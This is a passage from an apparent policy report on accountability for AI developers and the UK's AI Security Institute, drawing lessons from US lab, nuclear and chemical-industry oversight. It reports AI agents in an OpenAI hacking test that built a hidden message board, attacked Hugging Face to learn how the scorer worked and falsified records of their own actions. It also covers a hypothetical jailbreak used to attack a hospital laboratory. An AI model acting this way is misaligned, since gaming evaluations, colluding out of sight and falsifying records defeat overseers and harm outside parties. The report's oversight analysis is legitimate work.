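Under a 2012 agreement, the Agriculture Department leads inspections of CDC's laboratories, and from 2015 CDC was to lead inspections of the Agriculture Department's. The anthrax accident tested this arrangement. Frieden closed the laboratory on 16 June 2014. The Agriculture Department's inspectors spent two weeks investigating, backed the closure on 8 July and sent their findings two days later. CDC completed its response on 25 July and published an account of what it had done. It also agreed that the laboratory would not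 work with the most dangerous pathogens again until the inspectors' findings had been resolved, so CDC could not reopen it on its own judgment alone.

The swap had flaws. GAO's *High-Containment Laboratories* (2017) found that the Agriculture Department had led at least three inspections of its own laboratories after agreeing to leave them to CDC. Officials said they had overlooked the change. CDC's inspectors still joined inspections of CDC's laboratories, because they knew more about human diseases. GAO's *High-Containment Laboratories* (2016) had reported that the programme referred incidents at various laboratories for further investigation and possible enforcement, but did not refer two 2014 incidents at the health department, CDC's parent. GAO did not prove favouritism and blamed the lack of consistent written criteria, but this kind of result makes people suspect favouritism.

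An outside inspector can also miss mistakes. In May 2015 the Defense Department discovered that one of its laboratories had sent live anthrax to nearly 200 others over 12 years. This mistake was much like CDC's, and years of federal oversight had not caught it.

GAO recommended that the programme regularly assess the risks of its structure, for instance by commissioning outside reviews. The programme commissioned one, which made eight recommendations in March 2019. GAO publishes the status of its own recommendations, so anyone can look up what the two agencies did about each one. By September 2020 it had marked all 11 of its 2017 recommendations as implemented. CDC still helps to regulate itself, whereas Britain put this work under a separate health and safety agency.

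### Nuclear weapons sites and the duty to reply

GAO judged the pathogen programme by five tests: independence, the ability to carry out reviews, technical expertise, transparency and the authority to enforce. In 2008 it had applied the same tests to the Energy Department, which owns the sites that build and maintain America's nuclear weapons. Contractors run most of these sites. The commission that licenses civilian nuclear power stations has no authority over most of the weapons work, so the department sets the safety rules and penalises contractors who break them. The law describes the energy secretary as both "operator and regulator".

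In 1988 Congress created the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board to oversee the Department of Energy. The Board is a small independent agency with up to five members, appointed by the president and confirmed by the Senate. It can station inspectors at the department's sites, demand documents, hold public hearings and summon witnesses, but it cannot fine anyone or shut down a plant. Its main tool is a formal recommendation to the energy secretary.

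The Atomic Energy Act makes these recommendations hard to ignore. The Board publishes each one, and the secretary then has 45 days, or up to 90 if the Board agrees, to accept or reject it in writing and publish the answer. If the secretary rejects any part and the Board stands by its advice, the secretary has another 30 days to make a final decision, publish the reasons and report to Congress. A secretary who accepts a recommendation must produce a plan for carrying it out, normally within 90 days, and must tell Congress why if the work will take more than a year.

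This worked well for recommendation 95-2. In October 1995 the Board urged the department to plan for safety as part of every job instead of treating it as a separate exercise. The secretary accepted in January 1996, and the department adopted the approach as policy later that year. Within about two years of the recommendation, the department had also written the policy into its contracts, under which a contractor that neglects safety can lose part of its fee. Nobody can say how many accidents this prevented.

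The department carried out Recommendation 94-1 more slowly. The end of the Cold War had halted much of the weapons production, leaving plutonium and spent fuel at several sites in forms not meant for long storage. In May 1994 the Board asked the department to deal with the most urgent hazards within two to three years. The department accepted, and its published promise made the later delay visible but did not speed up the work much. It fell so far behind that the Board issued a second recommendation in January 2000. Workers did not remove the last of the spent fuel from two ageing pools at Hanford, in Washington state, until 2004.

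The department also resisted the Board more directly in May 2018, when it issued an order that limited the Board's access to information and facilities and treated the safety of workers on the sites as largely outside the Board's remit. The Board protested and held public hearings. In December 2019 Congress amended the law to guarantee the Board "prompt and unfettered access" and to confirm that its remit covered workers, and the department rewrote its order the following year. The Board could not have won that argument without Congress strengthening its statute, and AISI has no statute that Congress could strengthen.

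### What made the difference

Outside inspection helped most when the inspector could arrive without an invitation and had a say in when work resumed. AISI decided for itself when to restart its risky cyber tests in October 2026. The Agriculture Department's role at CDC suggests a cheap alternative: another public body with the right expertise inspects AISI's test environments and has to agree before a suspended programme restarts. The National Cyber Security Centre is an obvious candidate, but it helped with AISI's repairs, so it would be inspecting some of its own work.

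NIH's guidelines were enforceable because NIH funded the research, and the Board's advice became enforceable once the department put it into contracts. In both cases, the people facing sanctions depended on the body that paid them. AISI depends on ministers in the same way, so the Cabinet Office could withhold the budget for dangerous tests until an outside reviewer had approved the controls. This would not constrain a developer funded by private investment. Some developers sell to governments, but few would lose as much from a cancelled contract as a university biologist would from a cancelled grant.

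The duty to reply is probably the easiest of these arrangements to copy. If a reviewer such as METR made recommendations to AISI, the responsible minister could promise to publicly accept or reject each one within 45 days. Unlike the energy secretary's legal duty, this promise would not bind the minister's successors. Somebody should also check a few years later that the changes still cover the work being done, as the anthrax laboratory's history shows.

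### Where the comparison with AI is weak

CDC's scientists broke existing rules or worked without rules that should have existed. Microbiologists know how to kill anthrax, for example by boiling it for ten minutes, so an inspector can ask for the written method and check it against published research. Nobody has an equivalent method for making a capable AI agent safe to test, so an inspector of AISI would often be judging decisions that experts still dispute. This is less true of the July 2026 incident, because engineers know how to cut off an internet connection.

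The hazards also changed at different speeds. NIH could leave its guidelines almost unchanged for 30 months because the feared epidemic never came and the risks looked smaller with experience. AI models have become more capable every few months. If a reviewer took nearly two and a half years, as the FDA did over the smallpox vials, the review would describe models that were no longer in use.

CDC could also identify who had been near the anthrax and offer them antibiotics, whereas the people AISI's agents approached were strangers on the internet.

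Most importantly, the American outsiders oversaw public bodies or people who depended on public money. Their methods could be applied to AISI with little change, but they are much less useful for overseeing an AI developer, whose position is closer to that of the gene-splicing companies of the 1970s.

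## When do companies keep to voluntary safety guidelines?

According to Johnson, most gene-splicing companies in the 1970s followed NIH's guidelines although nobody could force them to. Researchers have since measured how well voluntary rules work in other industries, most thoroughly where the law requires companies to report their pollution. Companies keep their promises much better when outsiders can check.

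### Responsible Care in the chemical industry

A leak from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984 and damaged the reputation of the whole chemical industry. Between 1980 and 1990, the share of the American public with a favourable view of the industry fell from 30% to 14%. In October 1989 the industry's main US trade association, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, responded with a programme called Responsible Care, which every member had to adopt. The programme had ten principles and six codes, with more than 100 management practices between them.

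The codes required firms to have certain procedures but set no targets for results. The pollution code, for example, required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without specifying an amount, so a company could arguably comply by using less paper in its offices. Each firm assessed its own progress once a year, and its chief executive signed the result. The association could expel a member that persistently ignored the codes, but had never done so. One board member called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Enforcement was weak partly because competition law limits how far rival companies can go in punishing each other.

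King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether the programme reduced pollution. They used the Toxics Release Inventory, a federal database to which American factories must report their emissions. Their sample covered 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 firms from 1987, before the programme began, to 1996. About 130 of the firms took part in 1990 and 160 by 1996. The participants were mostly large companies and owned roughly a third of the facilities.

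King and Lenox weighted each of 246 chemicals by its toxicity, because a total in pounds would have counted food colouring the same as a war gas. A pound of arsenic counted 5,000 times as much as a pound of isopropyl alcohol. They then predicted each plant's emissions from its size, its branch of the industry and the year, and subtracted the prediction from its actual emissions. A positive result meant the plant was dirtier than its peers. A firm counted as improving if the average result for its plants, weighted by their size, fell from one year to the next.

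King and Lenox found no evidence that members cut their pollution faster than non-members. Relative to their peers, members improved more slowly. The firms that joined tended to be dirtier than others in their sector to begin with, but the comparison accounted for this and for lasting differences between firms.

One explanation is that membership let poor performers enjoy the programme's good name without doing the work, because outsiders could not easily tell a firm that followed the codes from one that had adopted them only on paper. The emissions data cannot prove that any manager reasoned this way. They also don't measure some of the codes' aims, such as better emergency planning. Non-members may have copied good ideas from members, which would have narrowed the gap between them, but this would not explain why members fell behind.

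The industry as a whole was getting cleaner. Lenox attributed this mainly to public pressure and more efficient production, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). By then the trade association had replaced the old codes with a new management system and added a compulsory security programme, with outside verification. King later wrote, citing a federal government report, that the study had helped bring about the reform.

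The study was possible only because the law required both members and non-members to report their emissions in the same form. Nobody publishes comparable yearly figures for AI developers, so a similar failure among them would be much harder to find.

### Self-policing with inspectors nearby

The US Environmental Protection Agency reduces penalties for companies that look for their own violations, report them promptly and correct them. A company that uses this policy is in effect promising to police itself. In *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, Short and Toffel (2010) asked which companies keep that promise. They studied American industrial facilities subject to the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003 to see whether those that made this promise went on to comply better with the law.

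Facilities were more likely to follow through if regulators watched them and their competitors closely, and also if they had volunteered without an explicit threat of punishment. These findings are compatible because frequent inspections are likely to expose an empty promise, while a company that signs up to escape a particular threat has little reason to continue once the threat has passed.

Facilities with a poor record of compliance were significantly less likely to keep their promise. This weakens the case that voluntary rules will reform the worst companies in an industry. Short and Toffel concluded that self-regulation can be useful but cannot replace traditional enforcement. Their evidence is observational, and heavily inspected facilities may differ from others in ways that also affect compliance. Still, their findings are consistent with what happened in the chemical industry.

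### Nuclear operators that inspect each other

American nuclear operators went much further than the chemical companies. After the Three Mile Island accident of 1979, in which a reactor in Pennsylvania partly melted, they founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). E&E News' *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* reports that every US utility with a nuclear plant now belongs to it. According to a description in the files of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the industry's regulator, the industry oversees INPO but gave it the authority to press any member for changes.

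INPO's inspection teams include staff on loan from other plants, who know from experience where problems tend to go unnoticed. The teams assess a plant against standards that the industry helped to write. If the plant falls far enough short, INPO issues an "area for improvement", according to one of its officials in ANS's *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth* (2026). Between visits, INPO collects operating data that a utility can use to compare its reactors with each other and with the rest of the industry.

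Ellis, a former head of INPO, gave several reasons for its success in a talk at Stanford. Chief executives attend the inspectors' debriefings and meet each other at a conference, so the person who can pay to fix a problem hears about it. INPO gives plants numerical grades, which can affect their insurance rates. It also keeps its assessments confidential, which encourages operators to be frank, but means that people who live near a plant can't see how it scored.

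INPO cannot close a reactor, but it can take its assessment to the NRC, which can inspect the plant itself. King and Lenox report that INPO has done this twice, and that in one case the NRC ordered a shutdown. INPO seldom has to do this, because its members know that it can. The two bodies also work together openly, and jointly wrote the NRC's *The United States of America Tenth National Report* (2026) for an international convention on nuclear safety.

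Ho Nieh, the NRC's chair, told E&E News that INPO's process was "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does". This is strong evidence that an industry body can inspect more strictly than the state, but weaker evidence that the industry could do without the state. When a White House commission considered a body like INPO for oil drilling after the Deepwater Horizon spill, its co-chairman, Bill Reilly, said any such body would supplement strong federal regulation, according to Claims Journal (2010).

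The United States has had no nuclear accident comparable to Three Mile Island since 1979. Nobody can say how much of this is due to INPO, because the NRC also tightened its rules after that accident. Inspectors from both bodies also missed serious damage at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, where workers discovered in 2002 that acid had eaten most of the way through the lid of the reactor vessel.

### Conditions for success

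In the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King says effective programmes have three things. People outside the industry put pressure on members through campaigns or the threat of regulation. An impartial party, often from outside, checks whether members comply. Members also have a forum to discuss and change the rules.

INPO's members also know that they will all suffer if one of them has an accident. That helps, but it cannot be enough, because chemical companies shared a bad reputation after Bhopal and many still did too little. Lenox (2004) explains in *The prospects for industry self regulation of environmental externalities* that each firm is tempted to leave the expensive precautions to the others, since the whole industry suffers when one firm fails. A shared reputation gives companies a reason to set up a programme, but they need inspections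 and penalties to make sure members follow it.

| Condition | Early Responsible Care | INPO | AI developers in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pressure from outside | Public opinion; the association never expelled anyone | The NRC can close a plant; a poor result can affect insurance | Publicity, customers and a few new laws |
| Impartial checks | Firms assessed themselves | Inspectors from INPO and other plants | Outside evaluators, by agreement with the company |
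| Rules that someone can check | Procedures without targets | Shared performance standards | Each company writes its own |
| Shared cost of one firm's failure | High | Very high | Uncertain, because a rival may gain customers |

AI developers also differ from nuclear operators in selling similar products to the same customers, which the table doesn't show. A utility in Georgia can tell one in Illinois how it fixed a valve without losing any customers. But details that would help a rival AI developer make its model safer may also help it make a more capable one.

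### The promises made in Seoul

The companies that signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in Seoul in May 2024 promised to decide what level of risk from their models was intolerable and explain how they would stay below it. They also promised not to develop or deploy any model they could not keep below that level. They were to publish their policies by the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025.

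Publishing a policy is the easiest of these promises to check. METR's 2025 count suggests that eight of the twenty signatories had still not published one. Checking whether a company follows its policy is harder, because each company chose its own thresholds, measured its own models against them and could rewrite them later. Members of Responsible Care similarly set their own pollution targets.

Disputes over voluntary commitments tend to end without a ruling, as happened after Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025. Google published the model's first safety documents some weeks after the launch. That August, sixty British parliamentarians accused the company in an open letter of breaking its Seoul commitments, and Google replied that it was keeping them. The commitments did not set an exact deadline for such documents or name anyone who could settle the dispute.

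Companies can also break a rule without meaning to. In May 2025 Anthropic released its first models with classifiers that block help with biological weapons, but it left some of its own traffic unprotected. The lapse lasted eleven months, until April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. To its credit, Anthropic disclosed the lapse in a report in August 2026, but a less scrupulous company could have kept quiet.

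Outside checks have begun. In February and March 2026, METR ran a trial assessment of the risk that AI agents inside the leading companies would act against their developers' wishes. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) records that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR documented dozens of incidents, across all the major companies, in which agents had clearly gone against what people wanted. Outsiders would not have learned this much from company policies. But these four companies had agreed to take part, and sixteen of the twenty Seoul signatories did not take part.

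### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic published its first safety policy in 2023, before the Seoul summit, and promised to pause training if its models' abilities outran its safety measures. In February 2026 it removed the commitment to pause unilaterally, arguing that the world might end up less safe if one careful developer stopped while less careful ones continued.

The argument is reasonable, and research on free riding would predict it. A company that stops alone bears the full cost and prevents only part of the danger. But Anthropic could have made the same argument in 2023, when it already had competitors. The promise lasted as long as nobody expected it to apply soon, and outsiders had no way to hold the company to it. In November 2026 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, organised a statement that called Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The Next Web (2026) reported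 in *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* that the organisers cited the change.

Less than two weeks later, Anthropic slowed down anyway. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) announced on 30 November that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of building a model. Anthropic had also stopped the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. As an experiment, it would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model in research on making models more capable. Amodei said no particular incident had prompted the delay.

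A delay of this kind costs a company money, so it is better evidence of good faith than a policy document. Its effect on safety is probably small. *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (AI Futures Project, 2026) estimates that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, at most about 7% of a six-week pause. Anthropic's smaller experiments and its competitors' work continue in the meantime. The estimate measures only time, so the company may gain more than it suggests if the six weeks produce better security.

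Outsiders also have less basis for challenging the company over the November delay than they had under the old promise. The 2023 policy set out in advance the conditions for a pause, so critics could at least argue that those conditions had been met. Amodei chose when the November delay would begin and how long it would last, and he can end it when he chooses.

After the summer's incidents, OpenAI and Anthropic also reported slowing some of their reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for completing tasks (Cotra 2026, *Evidence about risk should be transparent*). So companies do sometimes restrain themselves, particularly after a public embarrassment, but this doesn't show that they would do so for months while a competitor pulled ahead.

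### METR's reviews of Anthropic

When Anthropic changed its policy, it also took on more outside review, and the results are the best evidence so far on how voluntary checks work in AI. On 14 August 2026 it published its *Risk Report* (2026), which covers its models up to 15 July. The company raised its estimate of the risk that misaligned models would cause catastrophic harm from "very low" to "low".

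METR reviewed that part of the report in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed, as their best guess, that the risk was low. But they thought this was mainly because the models were not yet capable of catastrophic harm, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect an increase in risk.

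METR's reviewers had worked only from the internal version of the report, which contained examples that Anthropic left out of the public one. These examples led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A careful reader of the public report would therefore have been too reassured, and would not have known this without METR.

Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it. Anthropic removed nothing, and METR changed none of its conclusions. This was generous, given how critical the review was, but a less generous company could have suppressed it under the same terms.

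The terms improved that autumn. In September Amodei had promised that Anthropic would give outside evaluators ongoing access much like an employee's. According to the journalist Akinai Kanehiro (2026), the company announced on 15 October that six people from METR had begun to receive this access, along with company hardware and a place to work. The company also said it could not veto the publication of their risk analysis. It could still redact confidential information.

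That exception turned out to be large. The team's first major publication was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how far AI was speeding up the company's own research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. It told METR that it did so to protect information that could help other developers move faster. METR was free to publish its main conclusions and to say that important evidence was missing, and it did both.

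Anthropic's reason for the redactions is plausible, because publishing methods that speed up AI development could intensify a race between AI companies. But a company would also want to hide such methods for commercial reasons, and readers cannot tell which motive led to a given redaction. Much of the redacted evidence was also open to several interpretations, so another expert might have read it differently from METR.

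In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold. Anthropic had also updated its threshold for automated AI research since its previous risk report. A company can have good reasons to revise a threshold as it learns more. But an outside reviewer can only state its disagreement when the company sets the threshold, revises it and decides whether its models have crossed it.

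The critic Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR lacks the independence, staff and authority to be one. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges points out that rules on auditors' independence would probably bar some of these METR staff from auditing a company's accounts. A company can also ask embedded evaluators to leave, unlike the supervisors that regulators place inside banks, to whom Amodei had compared them.

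METR's October review was too harsh to have come from a captive reviewer, which weakens the charge that friendships decide its conclusions. Gyges's objection that METR lacks authority is harder to answer. Anthropic invited METR in and can withdraw the invitation, and six people cannot watch all of a large company's work.

Preparing records for outside reviewers may still help a company find its own mistakes. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how the company first searched its records for unauthorised hacking by its models in July. It scanned about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents, but missed a whole set of tests with internet access. Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January 2026, only while putting together transcripts to share with METR.

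### How METR investigated OpenAI by invitation

METR's work at OpenAI in the summer of 2026 shows what an investigation can achieve with a company's consent and where the company can stop it. In July, OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill, on tens of thousands of AI agents that were supposed to work in isolation. Some of the tasks were impossible. While looking for ways to cheat, the agents found a software store they could all access and turned part of it into a message board. About 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files there. Around 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, mostly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked.

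On 28 July METR described what an independent investigation of such an incident might look like, and the next day it reached an agreement with OpenAI. Three investigators planned to spend two days at the company. At first they had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the attack. After they pointed out the gaps, OpenAI invited them back twice and gave them more. By the end of six days, METR had about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' private reasoning, and had spoken in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. It estimated that the transcripts covered a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board during the attack.

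METR could not have gathered this material from outside. The material showed that many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task and joined in anyway, and that some had learned to falsify records of their own actions. About 7% of the transcripts contained such falsifications, though the ones METR found were small tests. OpenAI would have struggled to convince sceptics of all this on its word alone.

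The agreement limited METR to seven questions, nearly all about what the agents did and why. It left out

- how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked and how far the intruders got into its systems;
- whether OpenAI's own investigation and its planned repairs were adequate;
- whether the attack was part of a wider pattern, and how training had produced the behaviour.

OpenAI also set a narrow period for the investigation, from 26 June to 13 July, the date of the last significant attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI's researchers had said that agents had been using unauthorised message boards in training since May. Agents also continued to break into OpenAI's infrastructure after 13 July. METR could not examine either activity. Nor could it question the internal model behind most of the attack, because OpenAI had shut the model down and restricted access.

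OpenAI could redact anything that was not already public. It allowed METR to quote only thirty passages of the agents' raw reasoning and removed some details of how the main model had been trained. METR says that, except where the report notes otherwise, no other redaction was important to its conclusions. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models, which it needed to read many long transcripts. GPT-5.6 Sol, which did much of the reading, was one of the two models that had taken part in the attack, and METR could not rule out that it had misled the researchers.

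METR also wanted companies to keep inviting investigators, and worried that a report that embarrassed OpenAI would discourage them. It admitted that this affected some of its drafting and editing decisions, though it stood by its conclusions. A regulator with a right to enter would face some of the same temptations, since it also has to work with the companies it inspects, but it would not have to worry about being refused access in the future.

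OpenAI published its own account, the *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, on the same day. In it, OpenAI discusses why safeguards failed and says that outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, helped validate key findings. METR had not seen this account in advance and did not check it. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, noted that OpenAI had still not disclosed some matters. The public therefore has a detailed independent account of the agents' conduct, but has to rely on OpenAI and advisers it chose for an account of the company's conduct.

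### Are voluntary rules worth having?

Companies can change voluntary rules quickly. Anthropic reported its three incidents on 30 July, and by the end of August *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) had described changes to the company's security and training. A parliament would have struggled to hold a first debate in that time. This speed also lets a company correct a bad rule within a month, which matters when its models change several times a year.

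The companies also know things that no legislature knows. Cotra, who took part in the OpenAI investigation, argues that talk of "auditing" AI companies is premature, because nobody has a settled way to measure whether a powerful system might try to escape human control. A model may do well on a safety test because its training taught it to pass such tests. Informal review lets evaluators try a method and drop it if it fails.

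METR has already learned a good deal this way. Anthropic gave it a sabotage risk report on 11 February 2026 and a revised version on 3 March, and METR (2026) reviewed both within weeks. The terms of its access have also improved. Anthropic could have vetoed an earlier review but could only redact a later one.

But learning of this kind depends on others seeing the evidence. Cotra concludes that safety standards cannot develop if everyone has to rely on a few people's private judgement. When Anthropic redacts most of the evidence behind a finding, METR's staff learn from the evidence, but the rest of the field has to take their word for it. Competitors also cannot copy a company's precautions when it keeps the details secret to protect its lead.

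Competition also makes safety promises harder to keep as the danger approaches. A company could easily promise in 2023 to stop at a danger it expected years later, but once that danger is near, stopping may mean losing billions in revenue to a rival. Even a company with good intentions faces this pressure. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, credits Anthropic with bold stands and a relatively strong safety culture, but still considers that culture inadequate.

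Voluntary checks also tend to miss the companies that most need them. Short and Toffel found that the facilities with the worst records were the least likely to keep their promises, and an AI company with a bad record need not promise anything. The public knows about Anthropic's missing filters and OpenAI's message board partly because those companies chose to disclose them and gave METR access. It may know much less about a developer that has disclosed nothing, and could easily assume that developer is safe. A voluntary system can even put honest companies at a disadvantage, if customers and journalists compare their frank reports with a company that has reported nothing.

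Voluntary rules can still be useful despite these weaknesses. INPO's inspectors go further than the government's, and METR has already seen more of how frontier developers work than most public bodies have. Unlike INPO, however, METR cannot take a bad result to anyone with the power to act on it. Even if METR's contract allowed it to tell AISI that a developer was ignoring its own safety policy, AISI could do little more than ask the developer about it.

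## Who answers for the decision to release an AI model?

In February 2026 Baroness Chakrabarti, a Labour peer, asked Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, which British regulators could block an AI system if someone found a significant risk in it before release. Narayan gave one example, the conditions that data protection law sets for fully automated decisions about people. He said that in most other areas regulators assess compliance after release (Joint Committee on Human Rights, *Human Rights and the regulation of artificial intelligence*, 2026). For most risks, therefore, the developer alone decides whether to release a model.

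### An imaginary release

A developer gives AISI access to a new model for three weeks. In the second week, testers find a jailbreak that gets the model to break into a simulated hospital network and lock its files. AISI privately reports this to the developer and advises it to postpone the launch until AISI has tested a fix. The developer blocks the wording that AISI used, judges that few criminals would find another that works, and notes that a rival is about to release a similar model. Its board accepts the remaining risk, and the company releases the model on the planned date.

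Six weeks later a criminal gang finds a variant of the jailbreak and uses the model to attack a company that runs blood tests for several hospitals. The gang steals patient records and shuts the laboratory for nine days. Hospitals cancel operations, and a patient dies after a test result arrives late.

This case assumes that the developer is a British company, the situation in which British law is most likely to apply. But the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee points out that firms based in the United States and China, outside Britain's jurisdiction, build most of the leading models.

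### The board

The directors decided to release the model. Under the Companies Act 2006 they must promote the success of the company for the benefit of its shareholders, while considering factors such as the effect on the community and the company's reputation. They must also use reasonable care, skill and diligence. But they owe these duties to the company, so the patient's family cannot sue them for a breach. Shareholders can sue on the company's behalf only with a court's permission, and courts seldom second-guess a commercial judgement that directors made in good faith. Minutes showing that the board read and discussed AISI's report would help the directors, even though they rejected its advice.

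Before the attack, no public body could make the board give its reasons. AISI could ask for them. The developer might have promised in its safety policy to write them down, but it could change that policy. This is an accountability gap in the strict sense. The committee warns of the same weakness in its report, saying that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee "action when public and company safety assessments differ".

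### AISI and the minister

AISI decided to report its finding privately and not to warn the public. It answers to ministers for that choice, and they can ask it to explain why.

If AISI told the minister about the weakness before the launch, the minister also had to decide how to respond. The minister could have called the developer's chief executive, asked the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) to alert hospitals, or issued a public warning, as two ministers did about Mythos Preview in April 2026. None of these would have stopped the release. Parliament could later criticise the minister for doing too little, but the minister could fairly reply that the decision to release the model belonged to the company.

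If AISI did not tell the minister about a problem it had found, Parliament would ask why, and whether AISI had any rule about which findings go to ministers. Such a rule would protect AISI's staff as well as the public, because nobody would have to decide during a hectic launch week whether a problem was serious enough to pass on.

### The regulators

The Information Commissioner would investigate the theft of patient records, beginning with the laboratory company, which had a legal duty to protect them. In a similar case in March 2025, the Commissioner fined Advanced, a software supplier to the National Health Service, £3.07 million for security failings after a ransomware attack. The Commissioner would have much less to investigate at the AI developer, which never held the records.

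Ofcom enforces the Online Safety Act, which covers search engines, pornography sites and services where users share content. Narayan told the Joint Committee on Human Rights that some AI chatbots fell outside these categories and that the government had asked Parliament for the power to include them. But Ofcom's main concerns are illegal content and children's safety, and it does not judge how good a model is at hacking. Health regulators would ask whether the hospitals had planned for the loss of their laboratory.

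All these regulators could act more easily against the victims of the attack than against the company whose model the gang used. Just before AISI's founding, Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, told the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee that only a few regulators had the scope and powers to look beyond the organisations using a model to its developer (*Large language models*, 2023). At the same hearing, Florian Ostmann of the Alan Turing Institute said that some regulators could not make their own rules and that others had to go to court to enforce rules.

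### The courts

Narayan told the human rights committee that people who suffer loss or injury from AI can seek compensation in contract or in tort, the law of civil wrongs. The patient's family has no contract with the developer, so it would probably have to prove negligence. It would first need to persuade a judge that the developer owed the patient a duty of care. English courts are reluctant to make one party pay for a stranger's deliberate crime, but they sometimes do when that party helped create the danger.

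The Consumer Protection Act 1987 lets people claim for injuries from a defective product without proving negligence. But the Act applies to goods, and a model that customers use over the internet may not count as goods.

AISI's report would be valuable evidence in either claim, because it would prove that the developer knew of the weakness before the launch. A judge could order the developer to disclose the report, since a promise of confidentiality does not by itself keep a document out of a civil case, but the government could object on national security grounds. The family would also have to at least suspect that AISI had tested the model.

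The family would have even more trouble suing AISI. AISI is not a separate legal person, so the claim would be against the government, and courts rarely hold public bodies liable for failing to protect people from harm caused by somebody else. A court can decide through judicial review whether a public body acted lawfully, but AISI has no statutory duty to publish warnings, and a court would not order a minister to introduce a bill.

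A coroner might get more of an answer from the developer. Coroners investigate unnatural deaths, and they must write to anyone they believe could prevent similar ones. The recipient must reply within 56 days, saying what it will do or why it will do nothing. This could be the first time the developer has a legal duty to explain its precautions to a public official, although the coroner cannot punish a poor explanation.

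Ministers could also set up a public inquiry under the Inquiries Act 2005, with the power to compel witnesses and documents. An inquiry could examine everyone involved, including AISI. But ministers decide whether to hold one and set its terms, even though it might have to examine their own conduct.

| Who | Decision | Must explain it to | Possible consequence | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's board | Accepted the risk and released the model | Shareholders; a court if someone sues | Loss of investors or customers; damages | Yes: before the harm, no public body can demand reasons or stop the release |
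| AISI | Reported privately and did not warn the public | Ministers | New leaders, instructions or budget | Partial: Parliament may never learn that AISI gave a warning |
| Minister | Did not issue a warning or propose a law | Parliament and the prime minister | Criticism or loss of office | Partial: the minister answers for inaction but had no power over the release |
| Sector regulators | Investigated breaches in their own fields | Parliament; tribunals on appeal | Fines, mostly for the attacked organisations | Yes: no regulator is responsible for a general-purpose model's hacking ability |
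| Courts | Decide whether the developer must pay | Higher courts on appeal | Damages | Partial: the duty of care is uncertain and the evidence may be secret |

The clearest gap is in the weeks between AISI's report and the attack, when the danger was known and the harm could still have been prevented. Only the directors, who had already decided, had the power to act.

### How AISI answers to Parliament

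Ministers answer to Parliament for AISI's work. By convention, a minister must explain and defend the department's actions and correct any false statement made to Parliament. In theory a minister resigns over a serious failure, but ministers rarely resign because of officials' mistakes, and the prime minister decides who stays.

Since July 2026 it has been harder to tell which minister should answer. Koopman (2026), in *Government admits Burnham's Whitehall shake-up leaves tech policy in limbo*, reports that when AISI moved from the old science department to the Cabinet Office, Jonathan Reynolds's business department took over AI growth and investment. Lisa Nandy's culture department took over cyber-security policy and responsibility for the Information Commissioner's office. Narayan works for both the prime minister's office and the business department. Ball (2026), in *Burnham's First Week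 Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance*, could not tell how much of this work Narayan would oversee day to day.

After the imaginary attack, MPs might therefore have to question Narayan about AISI's warning, Nandy about the data regulator and the health secretary about the hospitals. Each could truthfully say that another department was responsible for part of the answer.

Each department also has an accounting officer, normally its most senior civil servant, who answers personally to Parliament for how the department spends public funds. If a minister wants to spend money in a way the accounting officer considers improper or poor value, the officer must ask for a written instruction. The officer then sends the instruction to the auditors, who pass it to the Public Accounts Committee, a group of MPs that examines government spending. In the imaginary case, the accounting officer might have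 to explain whether AISI's testing was worth its cost, but would not be responsible for the developer's response.

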